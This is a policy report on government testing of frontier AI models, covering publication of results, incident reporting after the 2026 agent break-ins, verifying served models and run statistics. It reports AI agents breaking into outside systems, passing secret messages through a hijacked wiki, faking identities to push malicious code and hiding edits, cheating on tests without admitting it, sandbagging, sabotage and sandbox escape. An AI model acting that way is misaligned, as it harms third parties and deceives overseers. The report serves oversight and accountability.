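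The published agreements also leave unclear which test results the public will see. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) has no clause on publishing test results, though it allows for separate binding agreements that could include one. Google DeepMind (2025) has promised "joint reports and publications" with AISI, but as part of their shared research. It could keep that promise by publishing joint papers on topics such as how to monitor a model's reasoning, without reporting whether Google's newest model is dangerous.

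AISI has published findings that a company would not have advertised, such as its September 2026 report on GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks in simulations. OpenAI either had no veto over the report or chose not to use it.

### How soon do AISI's reports appear?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) published its report on Mythos Preview on 13 April 2026, six days after Anthropic announced the model. AISI can work this quickly partly because it drafts and reviews reports before it receives a model, leaving gaps for the results. Even so, it estimated in an early account that its lightest, automated tests take one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting, and that its most thorough tests take several weeks. AISI therefore almost certainly had Mythos Preview before the announcement.

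AISI has not promised to publish results within six days. It published its findings on GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks 25 days after OpenAI began releasing the model, so early customers had already been using it for weeks. It published further results for the model on 1 December, 89 days after the release began. The second delay is less concerning because AISI had spent five months building the new test.

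### Few of CAISI's 40 evaluations are public

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 but has published only a handful. In late 2024, while it was still the US AI Safety Institute, it published joint reports with its British counterpart on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In September 2025, it published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It later published one of Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

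These four reports are less than a tenth of the total. CAISI may have published others, but the share would still be small unless there were many more.

The work that the centre has published under the CAISI name seems to be mostly about Chinese models. Its DeepSeek report used American models for comparison. The practical reason for this pattern is that DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so CAISI had no confidential access to protect. The political reason is that the centre's task list includes assessing the AI systems of America's adversaries. As a result, Americans can read their government's criticism of models that few of them use, but not its findings on unreleased American models.

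The Congressional Research Service noted that the early agreements with American developers included no commitment to publish test results. CAISI published occasional reports until June 2026, when officials reportedly told it to stop.

### The framework that only companies have read

The administration has been more secretive about the testing framework it completed in August under Executive Order 14409. The public can't see the framework's rules or the test results.

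Constantin (2026) reported on 3 August, in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, that the White House would not disclose what was in the framework or who had seen it. tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian report that cites Axios, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had seen a draft and commented on it. The White House also planned to present the framework to technology companies at a meeting that week.

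An official told Axios that the government would not necessarily publish any unclassified parts of the document. It would share the criteria for which models are covered, and the method for assessing their hacking abilities, only with the developers and researchers who needed them.

The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, and neither the government nor the companies had to release the results of a review, CBS News reported. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, had written to the White House asking for it. Tim Harper of the center said the public had a right to know how the government interpreted the law. The White House does not appear to have published the framework since.

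By contrast, the White House and six companies published the safety accord they signed on 29 September. Publishing it could make a legal difference, even though the accord is voluntary. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* points out that the Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish companies that break public promises. It would be much harder to accuse a company of misleading customers about a framework they have never read.

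### What EU law keeps confidential

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain. The protection covers trade secrets, source code and information whose release could harm security or undermine an inspection. Officials may ask only for data they strictly need, must store it securely and must delete it when they no longer need it.

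This duty to protect information doesn't rule out all disclosure. If the Commission examined Heron, the imaginary model, it could presumably announce that Heron had failed a test while keeping the model's weights and the company's documents secret. But the Act doesn't require the Commission to publish evaluation results. The Commission must publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk, so the public should at least learn which models the strictest rules cover.

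The EU AI Act doesn't require companies to publish their safety tests. The only document Article 53 requires them to publish is a summary of the content they used for training.

The Code of Practice goes a little further. Signatories promise to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary of a model report must describe the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards "at a high level". Companies can leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and they need not publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one.

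Heron's developer would send the AI Office its full test results with sample outputs. The public might get two paragraphs stating that the company had tested for cyberattacks and found the risk acceptable. Readers could not tell from them that the company had given Heron too little computing power to complete the attack.

A reader in Europe may learn more from the risk assessment summaries that American state law requires large developers to publish, or from the outside evaluators who get access to released models under the Code.

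### What is public about six recent models

The table covers tests by government bodies, including what companies have disclosed about those tests. "Unconfirmed" means it is unclear from the public record whether there was a test or a report.

| Model | Government tester | Before or after release | What is public, and who published it | Method shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | AISI; Anthropic also mentions unnamed "government organizations" | Before the announcement, almost certainly; AISI tested a newer checkpoint by May | AISI published results in April and May; Anthropic summarised outside tests | Number of attempts, computing budget and limits of the simulation; checkpoint not stated in April |
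| GPT-5.5 | AISI | Unconfirmed | AISI published cyber results by May | Number of attempts and the simulation used |
| Claude Fable 5 | AISI and US officials, including CAISI | Before; CAISI also tested safeguards after release | Anthropic described the outcome; government reports unconfirmed | Total hours of testing, including by private testers |
| GPT-6 Astra | AISI; OpenAI also submitted it for US review; ENISA had access | AISI before; ENISA had access by a week after release began | AISI published results in September and December; US and ENISA results unconfirmed | Type of simulation; safeguards switched off for the December test |
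| Claude Opus 5.5 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Gemini 4 Argon | AISI | Testing under way on 12 October; timing not stated | A British minister confirmed the test but gave no results | Not stated |

AISI is the only government body known to have published its own results for any of these models. The US government also had access to several of them for testing, but the public has learned of its findings only when a company or an official chose to mention them.

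The amount of detail published about test methods also varies. For Mythos Preview, AISI published the number of runs and the token budget behind its charts, and pointed readers to a separate paper on how it built the main simulation. Experts can use these details to judge how much a score means. For Gemini 4 Argon, the public knows only that a test took place.

### When a company summarises a government test

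When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it also published its *System Card* (2026), more than 240 pages on the model's abilities and risks. About one page summarises cyber tests by an unnamed outside partner, very probably AISI. In both Anthropic's account and AISI's, the model became the first to finish a simulated attack on a company network, then failed a simulation of industrial systems.

The two accounts leave different impressions. Anthropic wrote that the model "solved" the company network, while AISI reported that it succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimated that the attack would take a human 20 hours, and Anthropic estimated "over 10 hours".

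Anthropic and the AI Security Institute also interpreted the failure differently. Anthropic treated it as a limit on how much the model had improved, while the Institute gave it less weight because the model never got past the office network. Someone who read only Anthropic's version might underestimate the risk to factories and power stations.

But Anthropic's summary also contains findings missing from AISI's report. The partner tested whether the model could break out of a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment. The model was very good at escaping through known flaws and configuration errors, but it found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date software. Anthropic also disclosed that the partner had tested an "early snapshot" of the model, while AISI's April report doesn't specify the version.

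A government report is therefore not always more complete than a company's. Its advantage is that the tester decides what to emphasise and has no product to sell. A company summarising the results can leave out a failure rate or a caveat, and readers cannot tell unless the tester publishes too.

Companies do sometimes report unfavourable results. Another unnamed partner gave Mythos Preview records of research that an AI had already begun to sabotage, to see whether the model would continue the sabotage. An early version actively did so in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic wrote that it was "disappointed" by how easily this kind of prompt swayed the model. It deserves credit for publishing the result, but outsiders who want to question the partner don't know who it is. In the same document, Anthropic names METR and Epoch AI, two private organisations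 that tested the model.

A company can also make honest mistakes in its summary. The day after publishing the document, Anthropic corrected its account of Eleos AI Research's findings on the model's welfare to match the latest version of Eleos's report.

The public knows about CAISI's praise of Fable 5's safeguards only from Anthropic. Anthropic's account might be accurate, or Anthropic might have left out reservations that CAISI expressed in the same conversation.

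### Why testers keep results secret

Some findings would be dangerous to publish. If AISI published the prompts that got an anthrax recipe out of a chatbot, other people could use them before the company had fixed the weakness. Even naming the chatbot might show attackers which product to target. AISI also bases its tests partly on sensitive information about how particular groups might cause harm.

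Publishing a test can ruin it, because developers could train their next models on the questions. AISI therefore asks companies not to log its tests. Even with developers, it tries to share enough to make its results credible without revealing its full method.

Companies also have commercial secrets to protect. When Anthropic argued that AI had not dramatically sped up its own research, it called its interviews with staff the most direct evidence, but also the evidence it was least able to support in public, because the details would have revealed how it had improved the model. It gave more information to external reviewers.

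AISI guards against leaks by giving each main company and each pre-release test its own code name. Only staff on a named list get access to the sensitive material. These precautions give developers more reason to be candid. If AISI had published Anthropic's list of weaknesses in Anthropic's own defences, AISI would probably not have received another.

### What the secrecy costs

Other scientists couldn't repeat AISI's tests of Mythos Preview, because Anthropic restricted the model to selected partners and AISI keeps many of its tasks private. AISI has released Inspect, the software it uses to run evaluations, but the software is of limited help without the tasks.

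Repeating a test matters because testers make mistakes. Anthropic found that it had wrongly marked some successful answers as failures in Cybench, a public set of hacking tasks, so its new figures may not match its old ones. Outsiders can check scores on a public benchmark, but with a private one they must rely on the tester to find its own errors. Cheating by models makes this problem worse. AISI found that models had cheated in all of its cyber tests, and readers can't inspect the runs to see which successes were genuine.

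Selective publication can also easily mislead a business choosing between models. If AISI publishes reports on three models and keeps its results for a fourth private, the business can't tell whether those results were unremarkable or so alarming that AISI didn't want to draw attention to them.

The public also can't check whether the tester is doing its job. CAISI's more than 40 evaluations could have been thorough or quick. When critics worry that White House officials might alter its findings, CAISI has no published record to point to in response. Companies and officials can also quote private results selectively, since nobody outside can look them up.

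Governments could reduce these problems without publishing anything dangerous. After each release, they could list the model and version they tested, the dates, the subjects covered and the computing budget, even if they kept the findings secret. This would expose gaps, such as a model that nobody tested for biological risks. Companies might object to a public record of tests on models they never release, but a short delay or a code name could address that.

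Security-cleared experts from outside the testing body could also read a sample of the full reports and say publicly whether the published versions were fair. The experts would have to be independent of both the companies and the ministers, and few people know enough to do the work.

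## What did each government learn from the AI agent incidents of summer 2026?

In the summer of 2026 it emerged that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had got into other organisations' computer systems, mostly while the companies were training or testing the agents. In the worst known case, in July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face's servers to look for the answers.

EU law required companies to report serious incidents, while the British government and the US federal government relied on companies to report them voluntarily.

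### From the first warning to public disclosure

According to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, the trouble began in May, two months before the break-in, when agents in training started leaving each other notes on an internal server. Some agents later used a flaw in that server to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. When a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

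| Date (2026) | What happened | Who found out |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents reach the internet without permission | A team inside OpenAI |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and the test continues | OpenAI's on-call staff |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it | The public; Hugging Face had also told law enforcement |
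| 20 July | OpenAI links the attack to its own agents | Hugging Face |
| By 21 July | OpenAI informs the European Commission | Commission officials |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | The public |
| 28 July | AISI discovers that agents in one of its own tests have targeted real people | AISI, then other British authorities |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that its models broke into three organisations | The public; the Commission already knew |
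| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research publish their findings | The public |
| 5 September | OpenAI confirms that its agents took over a German-language wiki | The public |
| 11 September | Researchers reveal that OpenAI agents targeted RubyGems in May | The public |
| 23 September | Australian officials disclose a June intrusion by an OpenAI agent | The public |
| 12 October | Britain announces plans for reporting AI incidents | The public |

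Hugging Face, the victim of the break-in, was the first to tell the authorities. It had reported the break-in to law enforcement by 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI might have found its models' connection to the break-in anyway, because an alert from its own network started its investigation on 19 July. No government test or inspection contributed to the discovery.

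OpenAI's disclosure also led Anthropic to check its own tests. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 runs and found three cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems. The models were not supposed to have internet access. An article on Mondaq (2026) attributes their access to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner.

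### What did the EU's reporting duty add?

The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that Commission officials said on 31 July that both companies had told them about the incidents before going public. Since OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and published it the next day, the Commission can have learned of it only about a day before the public did. OpenAI's notice was still well within the Code of Practice's five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches.

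OpenAI also reported the Hugging Face hack to the AI Office under the AI Act, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. It was less open about two other incidents.

Between 11 May and 2 July, OpenAI's agents used a dormant German-language wiki as a noticeboard. Outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, although its leaders had known about it for weeks.

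Press accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident to the EU. On 7 September the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* assumed he meant a report on the wiki. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported that incident. Regnier didn't name the incident in his published remarks. Euractiv is probably right, because it distinguishes between the incidents, and Regnier may have been referring to the report on Hugging Face. He also declined to say when the report had arrived, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI sent it "without undue delay", as the Act requires.

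The other incident involved RubyGems, an online software registry. Researchers said OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that it could not confirm the attempted attack, and that the agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to collect public information. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office was in contact with OpenAI about the incident but had not received a formal report.

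The reporting duty therefore seems to have produced a report on an attack that the victim had already made public, but none on two incidents that outsiders uncovered. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI interprets "serious incident" narrowly. The company may be within its rights, because the Act is vague about how serious an incident must be and nobody has shown that the agents' use of the wiki did measurable harm. But a report on agents secretly passing messages in May or June could have warned officials about the behaviour that later helped the agents break into Hugging Face.

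Analysts also disagree about whether the duty applied to the Hugging Face break-in. The AI Act's exemption for research and testing doesn't cover tests in the real world, and MLex (2026) says it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes from a closed test. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the break-in probably falls outside the reporting rules. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report it, but that companies may not have to report future incidents. A Commission official told Euronews that the Act can apply if an escape affects the EU market.

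The case for a duty to report is stronger because one of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already a commercial product. Digital SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that it was available in Europe. But an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the attack. If that model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a much better argument for not reporting the attack.

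The Commission's legal powers proved more useful after the first notice. OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent requests for information. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report of 14 October for this account, so the Commission's questions of 6 November were probably a second round. Without these powers, the Commission would have had to accept the companies' documents or hope for better ones. By December it was reportedly preparing formal proceedings.

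### What did American officials have a right to know?

No federal law required OpenAI or Anthropic to tell the US government about the incidents. CAISI's agreements give it access to models, but their published terms include nothing about reporting accidents. In June, Anthropic had promised to report malicious activity to the government as part of the deal that ended the export controls on its models. That promise seems to be about people misusing Claude, and it isn't clear whether it also covers Claude breaking into a company by itself.

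OpenAI (2026) doesn't mention notifying any government in its statement of 21 July or that month's updates to it. In September, according to PYMNTS, OpenAI said it was working with dozens of regulators around the world and that the industry had no established standard for disclosing unintended behaviour by models.

California's SB 53 was in force, but the Hugging Face break-in probably didn't count as a critical safety incident. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and the damage appears to have been far below $1 billion. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, but it is debatable whether they did so by deceiving the company, as the law's definition requires. If the incident did count, OpenAI had 15 days to report it, until about 4 August.

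An OpenAI agent got into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, and officials disclosed the intrusion only three months later. California's law would probably not have required a report of it unless it led to an injury or a much larger danger.

On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. The FTC can compel companies to hand over information, so it may obtain records that they have not published.

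### An investigation within OpenAI's limits

The fullest outside account of the break-in came from METR and Redwood Research, another independent research firm. They investigated at OpenAI's invitation, and no government had ordered the work. Their 91-page report, published on the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page one, focused on how the agents had worked together through a secret message board.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI also limited the review by METR and Redwood to the events of 7 to 13 July. That period includes the attack but not the activity in May, the alert of 27 June or OpenAI's response after the break-in.

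OpenAI described the earlier events itself. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the company's report that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. It deserves credit for publishing facts that made it look bad, but readers have only its own account of why staff allowed the test to continue in June. An investigator with legal powers could have chosen which dates to examine and questioned the staff.

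### What happened in AISI's own test?

On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving one of its test machines through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agents in one of AISI's hacking tests had been targeting real people and organisations since 25 July. AISI stopped the test within an hour of the alert and described its findings in its *Incident Report*.

AISI had run the test 122 times with seven models. It had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that went beyond the task.

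| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 misbehaved in about one run in five. That rate may not hold elsewhere, because one agent accounted for most of the activity, and later agents found and reused accounts and files that earlier ones had left online.

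In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the people who ran the project and invented identities to pressure one of them into approving the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI's report adds an independent source to the companies' accounts. Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators had wondered whether the companies' disclosures were a stunt to show off powerful products. AISI had no product to sell, and the report was embarrassing for it. The report also documented attempts to deceive real people, which AISI had never seen before. In Anthropic's three cases, the models instead got in through weak passwords or systems that required no login.

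AISI doesn't know when, or how fully, the agents understood that their actions were real. Some agents had faulty instructions that made the task seem impossible within its limits. But agents also broke the limits in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

The incident shows that a government test can put the public at risk. The safeguards AISI had switched off might have stopped the agents. OpenAI says the protections on its public products would have flagged the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. A tester that turns off such protections has to contain the agents in some other way. But AISI had no monitoring designed to watch this test as it ran, and it hadn't told the agents what they were forbidden to do online.

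AISI said it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, less capable models and had not reconsidered quickly enough. OpenAI had announced its own break-in four days before AISI's agents began targeting people, which gave AISI a recent reason to reconsider.

AISI reported the incident to the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency, and to the Information Commissioner's Office. It also suspended tests of Mythos 5, according to Eastern Eye. AISI has since promised tighter internet controls and live monitoring, and it is checking past tests for similar behaviour. It plans an independent review by METR, but is helping to decide what the review will cover. If ministers let METR set the scope, they could avoid the problem that OpenAI's limits created.

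### Had earlier tests given a warning?

AISI's tests had shown that the models could carry out such attacks. When OpenAI disclosed the break-in, it cited AISI's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as evidence that models could sustain long, complex cyber operations. AISI also found in July that models cheated in all of its cyber tests, which was a warning about their behaviour. But its researchers didn't expect an agent to invent people to deceive a stranger.

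DW reports that OpenAI had also delayed GPT-5.6's launch at the US government's request. But a pre-release review would probably not have covered the internal model that caused most of the damage, because OpenAI never planned to release it. AISI's agreements and the EU's Code of Practice have a similar gap.

The clearest warnings were in OpenAI's records from May and June. Officials could have acted on them only if a law had required OpenAI to report near misses or the company had chosen to share them.

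### Britain's plan for incident reporting

On 12 October, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. Infosecurity Magazine quotes him as saying that the changes would include "identifying and reporting on serious incidents and near misses". They would also make sure that serious AI incidents "can be properly reviewed".

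If the rules on near misses covered AI developers, they could go further than California's law. They could bring to light events like OpenAI's alert of 27 June, which came after agents had broken into a server but before they had harmed anyone outside the company. But Narayan also spoke of reducing AI risks to essential services, so the duty might fall mainly on organisations such as hospitals and energy companies. A hospital reporting an attack by an agent couldn't include what the developer had noticed weeks earlier.

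Members of the House of Lords wanted to give ministers a "kill switch", a power to order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The government rejected the idea. The Cabinet Office said that Britain could not "simply turn AI off", and that blocking access would not stop people from developing or misusing systems elsewhere.

It isn't clear whether the government's reporting amendments were in the bill by early December. On 30 November, Fischer and Presta wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that companies still decided what to report, when and how after their agents broke out.

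A legal duty to report incidents would also depend on companies noticing what their agents do. Neal Swaelens, who runs the security company Manifold Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that mandatory reporting would have little effect unless companies also monitored their agents as they ran. He cited the Medicare intrusion, which took months to come to light. Outsiders had to expose what OpenAI's agents had done on the wiki and at RubyGems. A British law would therefore probably need to require monitoring as well as reporting.

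## What can a government test establish about the model people actually use?

A government test shows what one version of a model did under particular conditions, in a limited number of runs. Customers may get a different version with different safeguards, connect it to tools that the testers never tried, and use it millions of times. There are seven such gaps between a test and everyday use, and testers need different kinds of access to close them.

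With black-box access, the lowest level, evaluators send a model questions and read its answers, as a paying customer does. Deeper access can include a version without safeguards, the model's written reasoning, or permission to train the model further. White-box access extends to the model's weights and the values it computes while producing an answer. Evaluators may also need company records, such as logs of how people use the product, because some questions can't be answered from the model alone.

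AISI has had several kinds of deeper access because companies agreed to it. The European Commission can demand white-box access by law.

### Is the tested version the one on sale?

Companies often keep working on a model while outsiders test it. After AISI published its December 2026 results for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI said that the institute had tested a pre-release version, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that Apollo Research, a private evaluator, tested a "near-final, representative version" of that model. The version may well have been representative, but readers have to rely on OpenAI's word. In spring 2026, AISI tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview and got noticeably different results, though both had the same name.

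Proof that the weights are identical would close this gap. The simplest tool is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file. AISI could record the hash of the weights it tested, and OpenAI could later show the hash of the weights it sells access to. AISI would still have to confirm that OpenAI's servers were running that file, either by inspecting them or by relying on special hardware that certifies what a computer has loaded.

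A different hash would show that the model file had changed, but not that the change was important. Companies often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, which may barely affect its answers. The tester would at least know to ask what the company had done.

The Commission could make this comparison because its procedural rules let it demand a model's weights and access to the computers that host it. The published agreements don't give AISI or CAISI the same right.

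### Checking a model's identity from its answers

Researchers have also looked for ways to check which model a service is running without seeing the weights. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes a provider that advertises one model but, deliberately or by accident, serves another, such as a version from the same family with 8 billion parameters instead of 70 billion. The advertised model gives each possible answer to a question with a certain probability, and an auditor looks for questions where the service's probabilities differ. A good method rarely flags an honest provider, rarely misses a substitution, and still works when the provider tries to evade it.

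*CertClaim* (2026) describes three families of methods for checking whether a service runs the model it advertises. The first compares the overall pattern of the service's answers with that of the advertised model. The second looks for a fingerprint, such as the wrong answers a model repeats when a question is at the edge of its knowledge. The third, for agents, tracks which tool the agent picks when several would do the same job.

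All of these methods compare the service with the model in a single reference configuration. If an honest provider rewrites its system prompt or changes how random the answers are, the service may look like a different model. Fingerprints can also miss a real change, because a derivative of the advertised model may still match it best. A later checkpoint is one such derivative, so a fingerprint could fail to detect the kind of change that AISI found in Mythos Preview.

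*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) warns that methods for identifying a hosted model from its answers alone often aren't robust against realistic substitutions, while many stronger methods need access that outsiders don't have. It proposes using the summaries of a model's reasoning that some services show their users.

A government tester is better placed than most outsiders to check the public version of a model because it has already used the original. It could ask both versions the same private questions and compare the answers. An unexpected difference would be a good reason to ask the company for an explanation, though it wouldn't prove that the company had substituted a different model.

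### Different safeguards, tools and budgets

Because AISI often switches safeguards off to find a model's upper limit, its results can overstate what the product would do for an attacker.

The December test, Zero Energy, differed from real conditions in other ways. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the simulated network had automated protection on its computers but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an attack. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored login details because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was also small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on.

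A mistake in the set-up made the task even easier. The models were supposed to break in from outside, but a misconfigured router let them reach protected internal systems from the start. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI said they had begun "from a position of assumed compromise". AISI plans to test both starting positions separately in the next version.

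The result is not a worst case, though. AISI said that better software around the model, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could improve its performance. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up but cautioned that it didn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

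Testers also have to attack the product itself to learn about it. CAISI did this in July 2025 with ChatGPT Agent, a tool that can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI gave CAISI's team early access to learn how the system worked, and the team then attacked the released version. It found two new security flaws, which it first thought attackers couldn't exploit. But when the team combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. A test of the model alone would probably have missed this attack, because it depended on flaws in other parts of the product.

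The product also differs between users. OpenAI can make GPT-6 Astra refuse more requests from users it considers high-risk, and it applies different rules to users under 18. It released GPT-6.2 Astra with strict cyber safeguards and required an extra review for wider access. A tester would need three kinds of account to find out what an ordinary customer, a teenager and an approved security firm could each get from the model.

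The timing of safeguard tests can also cause problems. OpenAI changed GPT-5.5's safeguards after AISI's tests helped it find weaknesses in them, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

AISI and CAISI get versions of models without safeguards when companies agree to provide them, and the Commission can demand such versions. Any of the three could buy an ordinary account to test the product as sold, though the company might suspend the account if it noticed the testers' attacks. OpenAI avoided this problem in 2025 by turning off its account bans for AISI.

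### Getting too little out of a model

A model may fail a test because the testers didn't bring out its full capability. The AI Security Institute reported in 2026 that raising the limit on how much computing an agent can use changes its measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve, and how fast AI appears to be improving. A tester who allows each new model more computing could therefore overestimate how fast AI is improving.

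Zero Energy shows how much a token limit can affect a test's result. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens and took 15.4 hours, about three times as long as the five-hour run that newspapers reported. If AISI had stopped every run at 50 million tokens, at least half of the successes would probably have become failures, and readers might have concluded that the model was unreliable at such attacks.

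A model could also deliberately do badly on a test, which is called sandbagging. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could do this without its monitors noticing, but researchers had told the model to underperform, so the finding doesn't show that Astra sandbags unprompted. In December 2025 AISI published a comparison of ten methods for detecting sandbagging, which it had tested in an "auditing game".

A model's written reasoning can help testers because it may reveal that the model gave up early, misread the task or held back. But this reasoning is becoming less dependable. In one experiment, OpenAI gave models instructions about the form or content of their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, GPT-6 Astra followed the instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. When OpenAI told Astra not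 to think about a history question, its visible reasoning described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, but it still answered the question correctly.

OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning it needs for a harder task inside unrelated text. This is reassuring for difficult tasks, but less so for easy ones, which the model can do without writing out any reasoning.

Cheating creates the opposite error, because a model that finds a shortcut may look more capable than it is. The AI Security Institute found that models often didn't mention cheating in their reasoning and didn't reliably admit to it when asked. Testers therefore need a record of what the model did as well as what it wrote.

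Each company currently decides whether outside testers can read its models' reasoning. Apollo could read GPT-6 Astra's reasoning but not GPT-5.6 Sol's, so it had to use the older GPT-5.5 for some comparisons. The Commission could demand the reasoning as part of an evaluation, but it might struggle to get the engineering help that companies have voluntarily given AISI.

### How many runs are enough?

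AI models don't do the same thing every time, so testers repeat a task and report how often the model succeeded. If they repeat it only a few times, the observed rate can be far from the true one.

If the true success rate is p and a tester does n runs, the observed rate will be within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) of p about 95% of the time. The Wilson interval, a standard measure of uncertainty, contains every value of p that is within this distance of the observed rate. The interval is about 11% to 60% for Mythos Preview's 3 successes in 10 runs, and about 31% to 83% for the newer checkpoint's 6 in 10.

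The two intervals overlap substantially, so ten runs of each checkpoint are too few to show whether the newer one was better at this task. AISI would need about 42 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 30% and 60%. Smaller differences are even weaker evidence. Digital Watch reported that GPT-5.5 finished the same simulation in 2 of 10 attempts, while AISI's later figure was 3 of 10, but a difference of one run is too small to support a conclusion.

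Testers who see no failures can still calculate the highest plausible failure rate. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n runs in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper limit of 26% after 10 failure-free runs. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% takes about 300 such runs. Dividing 3 by the number of failure-free runs gives the approximate upper limit.

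| Result | True rates that remain plausible |
|---|---|
| 3 successes in 10 runs | 11% to 60% |
| 6 successes in 10 runs | 31% to 83% |
| No failures in 10 runs | Failure rate up to 26% |
| No failures in 100 runs | Failure rate up to 3% |
| No failures in 300 runs | Failure rate up to 1% |
| 12 successes in 12 runs | Success rate of at least 78% |

The last row is GPT-6.2 Astra's result in Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and an unrelated technical problem cut the twelfth short. Twelve runs are plenty to show that a model can do something, but a customer wants to know whether it almost never makes a dangerous mistake, and showing that would take far more runs.

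Testers can often afford more runs. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per run, 300 runs of Zero Energy would cost about $50,000. The cost adds up when testers repeat this for every risk and every new version, and time may be the tighter limit. Apollo, for example, had three days with GPT-6 Astra. AISI has released a tool called optstop that runs a test only until the estimate is precise enough, which should make better use of a limited budget.

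These calculations assume that the runs are independent. In AISI's July incident they weren't, because agents reused what earlier agents had left online. A hundred such runs provide less information than a hundred independent ones. Clean runs also apply only to tasks like the one tested, however many a tester collects.

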